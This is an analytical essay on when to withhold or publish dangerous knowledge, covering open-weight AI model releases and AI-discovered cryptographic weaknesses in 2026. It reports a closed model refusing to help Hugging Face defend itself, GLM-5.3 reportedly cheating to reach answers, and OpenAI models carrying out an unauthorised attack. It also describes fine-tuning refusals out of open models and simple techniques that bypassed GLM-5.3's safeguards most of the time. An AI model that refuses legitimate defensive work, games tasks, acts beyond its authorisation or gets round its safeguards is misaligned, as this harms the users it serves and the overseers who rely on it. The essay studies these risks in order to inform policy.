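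Outside checks are probably uncommon even in AI safety research. Navaie's pilot study of ten papers, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found that only one met his standard for disclosure and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and he scored the papers alone, so the study can't establish how rare such checks are.

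### Signs of a sincere motive

Anyone can claim to be withholding a design for safety, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Conduct is better evidence if a holder who cared only about profit or power would be unlikely to act the same way. Suppose 80% of sincere holders would take some step, but only 20% of insincere ones would. An observer who started out 50% confident that a holder was sincere should be 80% confident after seeing the holder take that step. If both groups were equally likely to take it, the observer's confidence should stay at 50%.

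Four kinds of conduct seem useful as evidence that a holder's stated motive is sincere. A holder who fears misuse, unlike one who wants a commercial lead, has reason to give defenders what they need and to share the details with trustworthy rivals. A sincere holder can also say what would make release safe, such as a finished repair, because the secrecy has a purpose that may end. Third, the holder can accept outside review, which exposes a weak estimate of the danger. Navaie proposes such a review for hazardous AI safety research, with a named outside reviewer, signed reasons, a published explanation and a date for reconsidering the decision. Finally, the holder may give up money, credit or time.

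The table applies these signs to five cases.

| Holder | Sharing | Conditions for release | Outside review | Cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo, secret diving method | None | None | None | Possible payment |
| Szilard, chain reactions, 1939–40 | Proposed that rival laboratories exchange manuscripts | Papers would appear later, with no date set | Breit's committee, from 1940 | Delayed his own paper |
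| US government, Davida's device | Federal agents only | None | None | None, since Davida bore it |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Planned to tell some outsiders more | None stated | Promised independent auditing | None obvious |
| Microsoft, protein study | DNA companies and software makers | Release once the danger has passed | Expert committee decides who gets access | Ten months' delay and an endowment |

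Szilard's stated motive is credible, although British physicists had suspected him of wanting his patent for the money. Microsoft's is the most credible, but the company probably had little to gain from keeping the data to itself, so it was easy to be sincere. Its conduct is a good model for a company with more at stake, but does not show how Microsoft would behave in that position.

OpenAI's reasons for secrecy about GPT-4 look weaker than its reasons for holding back GPT-2. It released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It named no condition for ending the secrecy about GPT-4, and that secrecy also protected its lead. This does not prove that the safety worry was false. Critics also call Anthropic's stance on open weights commercially motivated, but either company could profit from a policy and still be right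 to adopt it.

Leonardo does poorly on this test even though he may have been perfectly sincere, because he trusted nobody enough to share the method and no committee existed to review it. A lone inventor can fail for lack of institutions, but a large company or a government does not have that excuse. Sharing with rivals is also a poor sign of sincerity when the holder distrusts those rivals. And some apparent sacrifices benefit the holder, because announcing that a product is too dangerous to release also advertises its power, much as Tartaglia advertised the gunnery tables he had burned.

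People who publish have motives too. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had listened to his ego during the dispute with the NSA. He remembered thinking, "Forget about what's right," because he would never have more influence on society. He later recognised his own reasoning in a documentary in which scientists tried to explain why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He still thought he would have done most of the same things, but he vowed never to decide like that again. One way to test researchers' motives is to offer a delay that protects their claim to have been first, as Breit did for physicists in 1940. Someone who mainly wants the credit can accept, while someone who believes the public needs the details now has a reason to refuse.

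## Releasing the weights of an AI model

An AI company that fears misuse of its model can delay the release, vet the users or watch what they do. It gives up all these options when it publishes the model's weights.

### What changes when the weights are public

As long as a company keeps a model's weights to itself, it can strengthen its safeguards when someone gets around them, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model.

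In 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. If those people had been running an open model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have found out.

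Training the refusals out of an open model costs far less than the original training and can leave most of the model's other abilities intact. On Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models, a search for the usual name for models altered this way returns more than 8,000 entries.

Permanence is also one of the reasons people want open weights. The supplier of a closed model can change it or switch it off, even when a business depends on it, while a downloaded open model stays the same. A hospital can also run an open model without sending its patients' records to another company. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

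### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to flood websites with fake text, so it released the model in stages. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term that Shevlane and Dafoe trace to computer security.

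The pauses produced some useful evidence. OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes a study in which people scored the models' articles for credibility on a ten-point scale. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little to what OpenAI had already released.

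By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, had published their own version of the full model. They trained it in August 2019 with code adapted from Grover, the fake-news program, and about $50,000 worth of computing. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Gokaslan also pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

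The students showed that two skilled people with plenty of computing power could copy GPT-2 within six months. A spammer without the skill or the computers would still have had to wait for someone else to publish it. So the students' evidence that the secret would not last was partly their own decision to publish a copy.

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he said that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them to prepare defences. He favoured publication both times, so his position does not seem to have depended on how dangerous he thought the models were.

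OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, gave the clearest demonstration of what the company feared when he used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments, and later withdrew them. People he tested could not tell them from real ones.

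Machine-written reviews and news sites became common a few years later, when much better models were cheap to use through online services. GPT-2 may have been too weak for spammers to bother with, so the lack of misuse in 2019 is poor evidence about whether its successors would be misused.

### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Users could train the safeguards out, so testing only the released version would have revealed little about what an attacker could do with the model. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore acted as a well-funded attacker would. They trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

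The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. The altered model may have been slightly better at biology than the other open models of the time. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study measured the right thing, which is what a skilled team could do with the model, but its result will become outdated because the team used the methods of 2025 and the weights will still be available when better methods exist. The comparison with other open models is also weak, because if each developer only has to show that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one published, they will all pass, and the danger may still grow a great deal within two years. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the same warning about papers that each add only a little to what is in print. Comparing each model with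 a fixed threshold avoids this problem, as long as the developer doesn't move the threshold.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, and filtered the training data for some of them to remove texts that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did much worse than the others on those topics but just as well on unrelated subjects.

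The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. Safeguards that developers add at the end of training had usually failed within a few dozen steps of this. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps on 300 million word fragments of relevant text. Anthropic reported a smaller success that year, when filtering reduced one model's margin above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third. OpenAI had also filtered some material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data for gpt-oss.

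Filtering the training data does not help much if the user already has the right documents. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool. A determined group with enough data can also restore what a developer left out, as other researchers partly did for human viruses with Evo 2.

A filter also has to find nearly all the dangerous text among billions of pages. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from the filter's mistakes. They steered the unwanted knowledge into one part of the model during training and then deleted that part. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the knowledge took about seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of making a model forget. In 2026 Dario Amodei mentioned newer work by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio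 on "modular training strategies" as another promising way to make open models safer.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is more practical for biology than for hacking. Few people who use a chatbot at work need to know what makes a virus more contagious, so a developer can omit that without making the model much less useful. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. A model without that skill would be bad at programming, which is the main thing many customers want a model for.

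### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on some tests. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by July 27. American officials were already considering sanctions against Chinese developers for alleged distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some officials reportedly wanted to stop American businesses from using Chinese open models.

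On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published a letter against "premature restrictions". Google and OpenAI signed later, and CBS News counts more than 70 signatories. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. It also argues that outsiders who examine a model can find its weaknesses and build safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Closed models, it adds, can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them gives a few providers control of critical technology.

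An article in Just Security added that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build such models themselves. If the United States shut down its own open models, they would use Chinese ones.

Amodei replied on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and whether the model does what its makers intend. Less capable models would be exempt.

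He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology. He feared that a capable model might soon help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even if everything went as well as it did with the Covid vaccines.

The two sides disagree most about what to do before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the developer to test first. Since nobody can recall the weights once they are released, a government that waits for a demonstration of harm will act too late to prevent it. Judge Warren reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article, and the argument is stronger here because a working tool is much closer to use than a magazine diagram. But testing first helps only if the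 tests can predict misuse, and the study of gpt-oss shows that even a rough prediction takes a lot of work.

The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. When a programmer repairs a flaw in an open-source program, everyone who uses the program has a reason to install the repair. But if a published model turns out to be good at designing attacks, researchers can't remove that ability from other people's copies, and the people most likely to misuse it will want to keep it.

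David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to Amodei's plan on other grounds. In Fortune (2026), he called a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He expected long queues, and thought the United States would fall behind China because China would not accept the same limits. Amodei had partly anticipated this objection by writing that the tests would have to be global. He thought China might agree to tests for biological risks, because a pandemic would threaten it too.

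### Commercial interests

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent company that had not signed the letter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business from cheaper competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei answered that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

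His opposition to a ban is mild evidence that he is sincere, since a ban would have removed some cheap rivals. But he supports other measures that would hold back the same rivals, including stricter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation.

The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir have argued publicly that such models will help their customers control costs. The Decoder also mentions claims that OpenAI still lobbies against open weights, even though it signed. Since companies on every side have money at stake, the best evidence about the danger comes from people who don't sell models.

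### Who holds the power

Fear of concentrated power is a better argument for releasing a model's weights than it was for publishing the hydrogen bomb's design. Readers of *The Progressive* could not build a bomb, but a small company can rent computers and run a published model the same day.

Nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded, but people who depend on a few suppliers for access can lose it. This happened in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable came back on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*,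 President Macron of France warned over lunch with President Trump that economies that build on American AI would be harmed if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

However, publishing a model's weights lets others use that model without giving them the ability to make the next one. Few companies can train a leading model, and those that publish theirs today may stop when it no longer suits them. Publishing weights also helps powerful users most, because a government with large data centres can run thousands of copies of a model, while a dissident may manage one.

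Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful model and keep it secret. Open models could help the people such a state threatens, but only with tasks where defence is possible. In biology, publishing a model's abilities would spread the power to kill large numbers of people without giving anyone a comparable power to prevent it. The argument from power is therefore a good reason to have strong open models, but not to publish every ability that the leading closed models have.

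### How far open models trail

When a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, defenders have time to prepare before an open model matches it. AISI tried to measure this period for hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. It also had them attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

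GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of a closed model from February.

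The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models did so on about 20. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts.

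Estimates of the gap differ, partly because the tests do.

| Who measured | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The last row comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, and is based on an index that combines several hacking tests. None of these figures predicts how a model would do against a company with alert defenders, which AISI's simulated network lacked. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try special methods to get their best performance.

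A four-month gap is only slightly longer than software makers typically took to repair a flaw in the Zero Day Initiative's cases. If a closed model finds a flaw on the day the model is released, the software's maker may have only just repaired it by the time an open model can find it too, and many users will not have installed the fix.

### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Vetted partners had access first. Z.ai argued that an open model would work as an "open shield" for defenders, but admitted that it would lose control of the model after the release.

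It had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that the management of open-weight risks in China was becoming more sophisticated. Critics doubted that the safeguards would hold once other people could alter the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* called them temporary guardrails, in contrast to the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

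In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported the results of Anthropic's own tests. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When Anthropic altered the weights, refusals on two of three sets of harmful requests fell from above 90% to 2% or 3%, with little loss of general scientific ability (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Several developers had published altered versions within days of the model's release.

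GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on the Chrome engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to vetted defenders in April, succeeded in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, GLM-5.3 spent a day finding new browser flaws and combining them into a working attack, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention.

In *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Ahmed (2026) thought this was less surprising than Anthropic made it sound. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 needs a lot of computing power to run, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The hardware requirement keeps out a teenager with a laptop, but not a criminal group that can rent or steal access to a server.

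Anthropic has an interest in the result, but this matters less because others reached similar conclusions. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model so far. The security firm Irregular ran 13 attack scenarios, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three and refused none. Irregular cautioned about memorised code, since a model that remembers a program from its training has an easier task. The safeguards' exact failure rates come only from Anthropic.

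### When closed models refuse to help a defender

An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI models carried out without authorisation, supported the letter's claim that defenders need open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that the model's guardrails could not detect that Hugging Face was defending itself. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, which reprints the story, Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly".

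Developers of closed models could avoid such failures by registering defenders and relaxing the safeguards for them. But a company in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval, and a small one may never have thought of registering. An open model is already available to anyone who needs it. The model that helped Hugging Face was the older and weaker GLM-5.2, though, so the incident is a better argument for publishing models of that level than for publishing GLM-5.3.

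### Was Z.ai right to publish GLM-5.3?

Criminal groups that could run a large model but not train one probably gained the most from the release of GLM-5.3. The strongest intelligence services probably gained less, because they have expert hackers and may have comparable models. Criminals could try to misuse closed models through stolen or false accounts, but the developers would be watching for them. If Z.ai had not released the weights, these groups would probably have had to wait some months for another company to publish a similar model. This assumes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and others would still have published theirs, and each of those companies can excuse its own release by saying that the others would publish anyway.

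The makers of the most important software had already used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders. Among defenders, GLM-5.3 was more useful to the thousands of smaller organisations outside such programmes. They could use it to search their own systems, but many depend on other people's software and have to wait for its makers to repair it. The break-even test usually favours publication for software because repairs work so well. It is less favourable for a tool that finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, and maintainers were already far behind with the flaws Anthropic had reported.

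Z.ai decided on its own to release the weights, although most of the people at risk had no connection with the company, and publishing brought it attention and customers. It warned the public, delayed the release and gave vetted partners access first, which is more than many developers do. But two weeks was far too short for most software makers to fix the flaws those partners found.

The evidence suggests that Z.ai published too early, although it could fairly object that a rival might have published first and taken the credit. If it had waited about four months and given many more vetted defenders access in the meantime, it would have kept most of the benefit and removed some of the harm. Releasing Kimi K3 is easier to defend because the model was clearly weaker at turning flaws into serious attacks, although its safeguards were no better. If either model had been as capable of helping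 someone make a pandemic virus, a four-month delay would have been far too short, since vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than patches.

### What American policy can still reach

Governments have most influence over a model before its developer publishes it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between American developers and the government on releasing leading models, and a testing framework followed in August. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed with the industry that banning open models was "a terrible idea", but argued that the government's risk review should cover them. Testing open models before release makes particular sense because their developers can't correct a mistake afterwards, as the developer of a closed model can. American testers can also examine foreign models. CAISI examined Kimi K3 a few days before the date Moonshot had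 set for releasing the weights, but it had no power to make Moonshot wait.

Export law is poorly suited to controlling published weights. A rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those trained with more than 10^26 computer operations). According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public, and officials did not think any existing model met the definition. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 rescinded it, including the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

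The June order against Anthropic shows how much more control the government has when a model is closed. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the department had never treated giving someone access to a model as an export, so a court might still disagree. But the order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled every copy. Members of Congress have since proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. Such a switch would work on a company's own computers, but someone who had downloaded the weights could presumably remove it.

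After publication, the government can still act against people and businesses connected to a model. It could order American websites to take down copies, forbid American companies to use them, impose sanctions on the developer, or prosecute anyone who commits a crime with the model. Criminals would keep their copies even if honest users obeyed these rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, concludes that current rules are not equipped for systems that nobody can recall, and therefore looks for policies between fully open and fully closed release.

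Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. The November rule targets one of these, computing power, by requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China. Amodei favours such controls because China makes few advanced chips, while critics in The Decoder argue that cutting off American chips mainly helps China's chip industry to grow. If the controls work, they will delay the next Chinese open model and give defenders longer to prepare, but they won't remove GLM-5.3 from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

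## Publishing what an AI system has found or can do

A company that keeps its model's weights private still has to decide what to publish about the model's discoveries. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced that decision over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July Anthropic published an attack in full. In November it showed a set of results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. In December the two companies announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but kept the methods secret.

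### An attack on an unused design

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check who sent a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which are still in development but could one day break RSA and most other signatures in use. They had entered it in a public contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds to choose new standards. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better way to attack it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

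*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the attack cut the estimated number of operations needed to find a secret key for one proposed version of HAWK from 2^150 to at most 2^108. Even 2^108 operations are too many for any computer, so the attack did not make HAWK easy to break. But restoring its security would have required keys about twice as long, which would have reduced the efficiency that was its main attraction.

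Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On July 28 it announced the attack in a post to NIST's public mailing list and released a paper with demonstration code. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), and the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning.

Full publication was easy to justify because nobody used HAWK, so an attacker had nothing to break, and the contest was meant to expose such flaws early. The flaw would probably not have stayed secret anyway. Hengyi Luo posted a preprint, dated July 17, when Anthropic's attack was still private, describing a weaker attack that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had found by a different route. But NIST had publicly asked researchers to look harder at the mathematical assumption behind HAWK, so rediscovery was more likely here than for a system that nobody was studying.

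Anthropic ended its report by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness that attackers could exploit at once.

### The lattice papers

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards approved by NIST, are gradually replacing RSA and similar systems. Like HAWK, they rely on lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November an unreleased Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind both standards. The method is "asymptotically" faster than earlier ones, meaning that it overtakes them as keys get longer, but only at lengths far beyond those in use. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

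According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, Anthropic shared the findings with several cryptographers on November 16 and also showed drafts to the American government. It published four papers on November 30. Three of them strengthened the case for a slower family of lattice systems, which lack the regular structure that the attack exploits.

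A private review made sense at first because people were already using the two standards. If Anthropic had published on the day of the discovery and someone had quickly extended the method to ordinary key lengths, users would have had no time to prepare. Anthropic tried to extend it that far and failed, and the reviewers agreed that the attack was impractical. After that, secrecy had little purpose because attackers do not have the quantum computer they would need. Cryptographers can use the papers to look for better attacks and plan replacements.

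### From rumours to official warnings

News of the review spread before the papers appeared. On November 25 Scott Aaronson, a prominent quantum computing theorist, wrote that AI companies almost certainly had unpublished cryptographic "bombshells". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, attributes much of the early panic to people misreading Aaronson. On November 29 Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer who had worked on the HAWK attack, linked to the website of a new group that advises on cryptographic breaks. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, The Block reported, and Weis had to explain that it was not an announcement.

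The lattice papers came out the next evening and seemed to offer a harmless explanation for the rumours, and NPR wrote that the fears had proved unfounded. Two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The NSA and two other agencies also announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They named no systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

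On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both also moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Bloomingbit reported that the price of Bitcoin fell sharply, but it also cited a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

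Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that before the rumours began, the NSA had asked both companies to stop this research, except in small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. The request followed the discovery about systems in use, so at least one company seems to have known of that discovery when Anthropic reassured the public about lattices. In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), AFP took the joint statement as a sign that the companies were continuing their tests.

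One argument for a pause is that a thief might steal any attack the AI companies find. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that these companies have proved hackable. The companies answered with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Small teams are better than a pause, because they can still find weaknesses early while fewer people learn the method. But teams that coordinate with the NSA also give their findings to an agency that reads other people's messages.

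The agency's warning is still fairly credible. Between 1975 and 1982 the agency had tried to slow the spread of civilian cryptography, but this time it was urging people to abandon systems it might have been able to exploit.

### Why the December methods stayed secret

| | HAWK | Lattice results | December weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What an attacker would need | Nothing to attack yet | A quantum computer larger than the Earth | Not public |
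| Time to replace the system | None | No replacement needed so far | Months for some companies, up to nine years for some government systems |
| Evidence of rediscovery | A second AI attack in the same month | None public | Two companies found weaknesses separately |
| What the finders published | Papers and code | Papers and proofs, after two weeks of review | Only that weaknesses exist |

The usual 90 days of silence about a software flaw would be far too short here. American government agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the remaining systems have until 2035. Some equipment has the old signature checks built into its hardware, so its owners may have to replace it. Whitehouse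 compared the job to preparing the world's computers for the year 2000.

Replacement will not repair all the damage either. Intelligence agencies store encrypted messages that they hope to read later, and a new cipher protects only new messages. Signatures are less of a problem here, since a forger gains nothing once computers stop accepting the old kind.

Others could easily rediscover the method before the work is finished. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses within months, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Suppose hostile groups have a 30% chance each year of finding the method, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that they still lack it would be about 84% in the middle of 2027, 24% at the end of 2030 and 4% at the end of 2035. On those numbers, the companies' secrecy would probably protect their own systems until they had replaced them, but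 it would probably not protect a government office that waited for its deadline.

Withholding the methods was still the right choice, because people can apply the existing remedy without them. By the break-even test, a warning that leads to the same repairs is safer than publication unless attackers are certain to get the method anyway. This assumes that people respond to a bare warning as well as they would to a published attack, which requires that they believe the warning and know what to do.

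### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Weis linked to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members, who include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, serve in a personal capacity. The group advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected, and plan for the failure of a system.

Anthropic had shown its lattice findings to several members, and the group published its own assessment the same evening as the papers. It found that using the new attack against the NIST standards would take far more computing than earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. It advised people to keep moving to the standards, to combine schemes that depend on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace any scheme quickly. It also said it expected other researchers to improve the attack, which a group that only wanted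 to reassure people would probably have left out.

The group has no power over AI companies and can review only what they show it. In the December 5 statement, OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned consulting the American government but not any review by independent cryptographers. Officials have publicly vouched for the discovery, and Whitehouse's confirmation is useful, but spy agencies are also likely users of a method for breaking codes. Two or three members of the group could examine the methods in confidence and report whether the weaknesses are real and how urgent they are. Showing the methods to all 21 members would increase the risk of a leak without improving the check much.

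### Alarm, vagueness and unpublished failures

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy of the lattice research, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the head of one cryptocurrency firm complained that Anthropic had scared people for no reason. The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought the result had not needed special handling and that weeks of silence had caused a panic.

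In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers. People had even taken the existence of a group for handling breaks as evidence of a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replied that the critics had wrongly assumed nothing serious was going on because the lattice result was harmless.

The critics have a good point about the last few days of the review. The reviewers presumably knew by then that the attack was impractical, and a short announcement of what was coming might have prevented much of the alarm. But if Anthropic already knew about the other weaknesses, it could honestly have promised only that the forthcoming papers endangered no system in use. Many readers would have taken this as reassurance about all the rumours and felt misled two days later when the NSA issued its warning.

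The official warnings were also vague. The agencies' joint statement gave no timetable or technical requirements and did not name the affected systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) observed. One answer is that owners do not need the names, because the advice is to replace all the older systems. The NSA did tell operators of national security systems to find out where they use vulnerable cryptography, prioritize equipment that is hard to update, and buy only products that support the new standards, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

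This is enough for an organisation that can replace everything at once, but most have to choose an order. The American deadlines for secret keys fall a year before those for signatures. That might be the wrong order if the weaknesses were more dangerous for signatures, and an ordinary owner could not tell. The agencies could solve part of the problem by privately telling the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids which systems to replace first.

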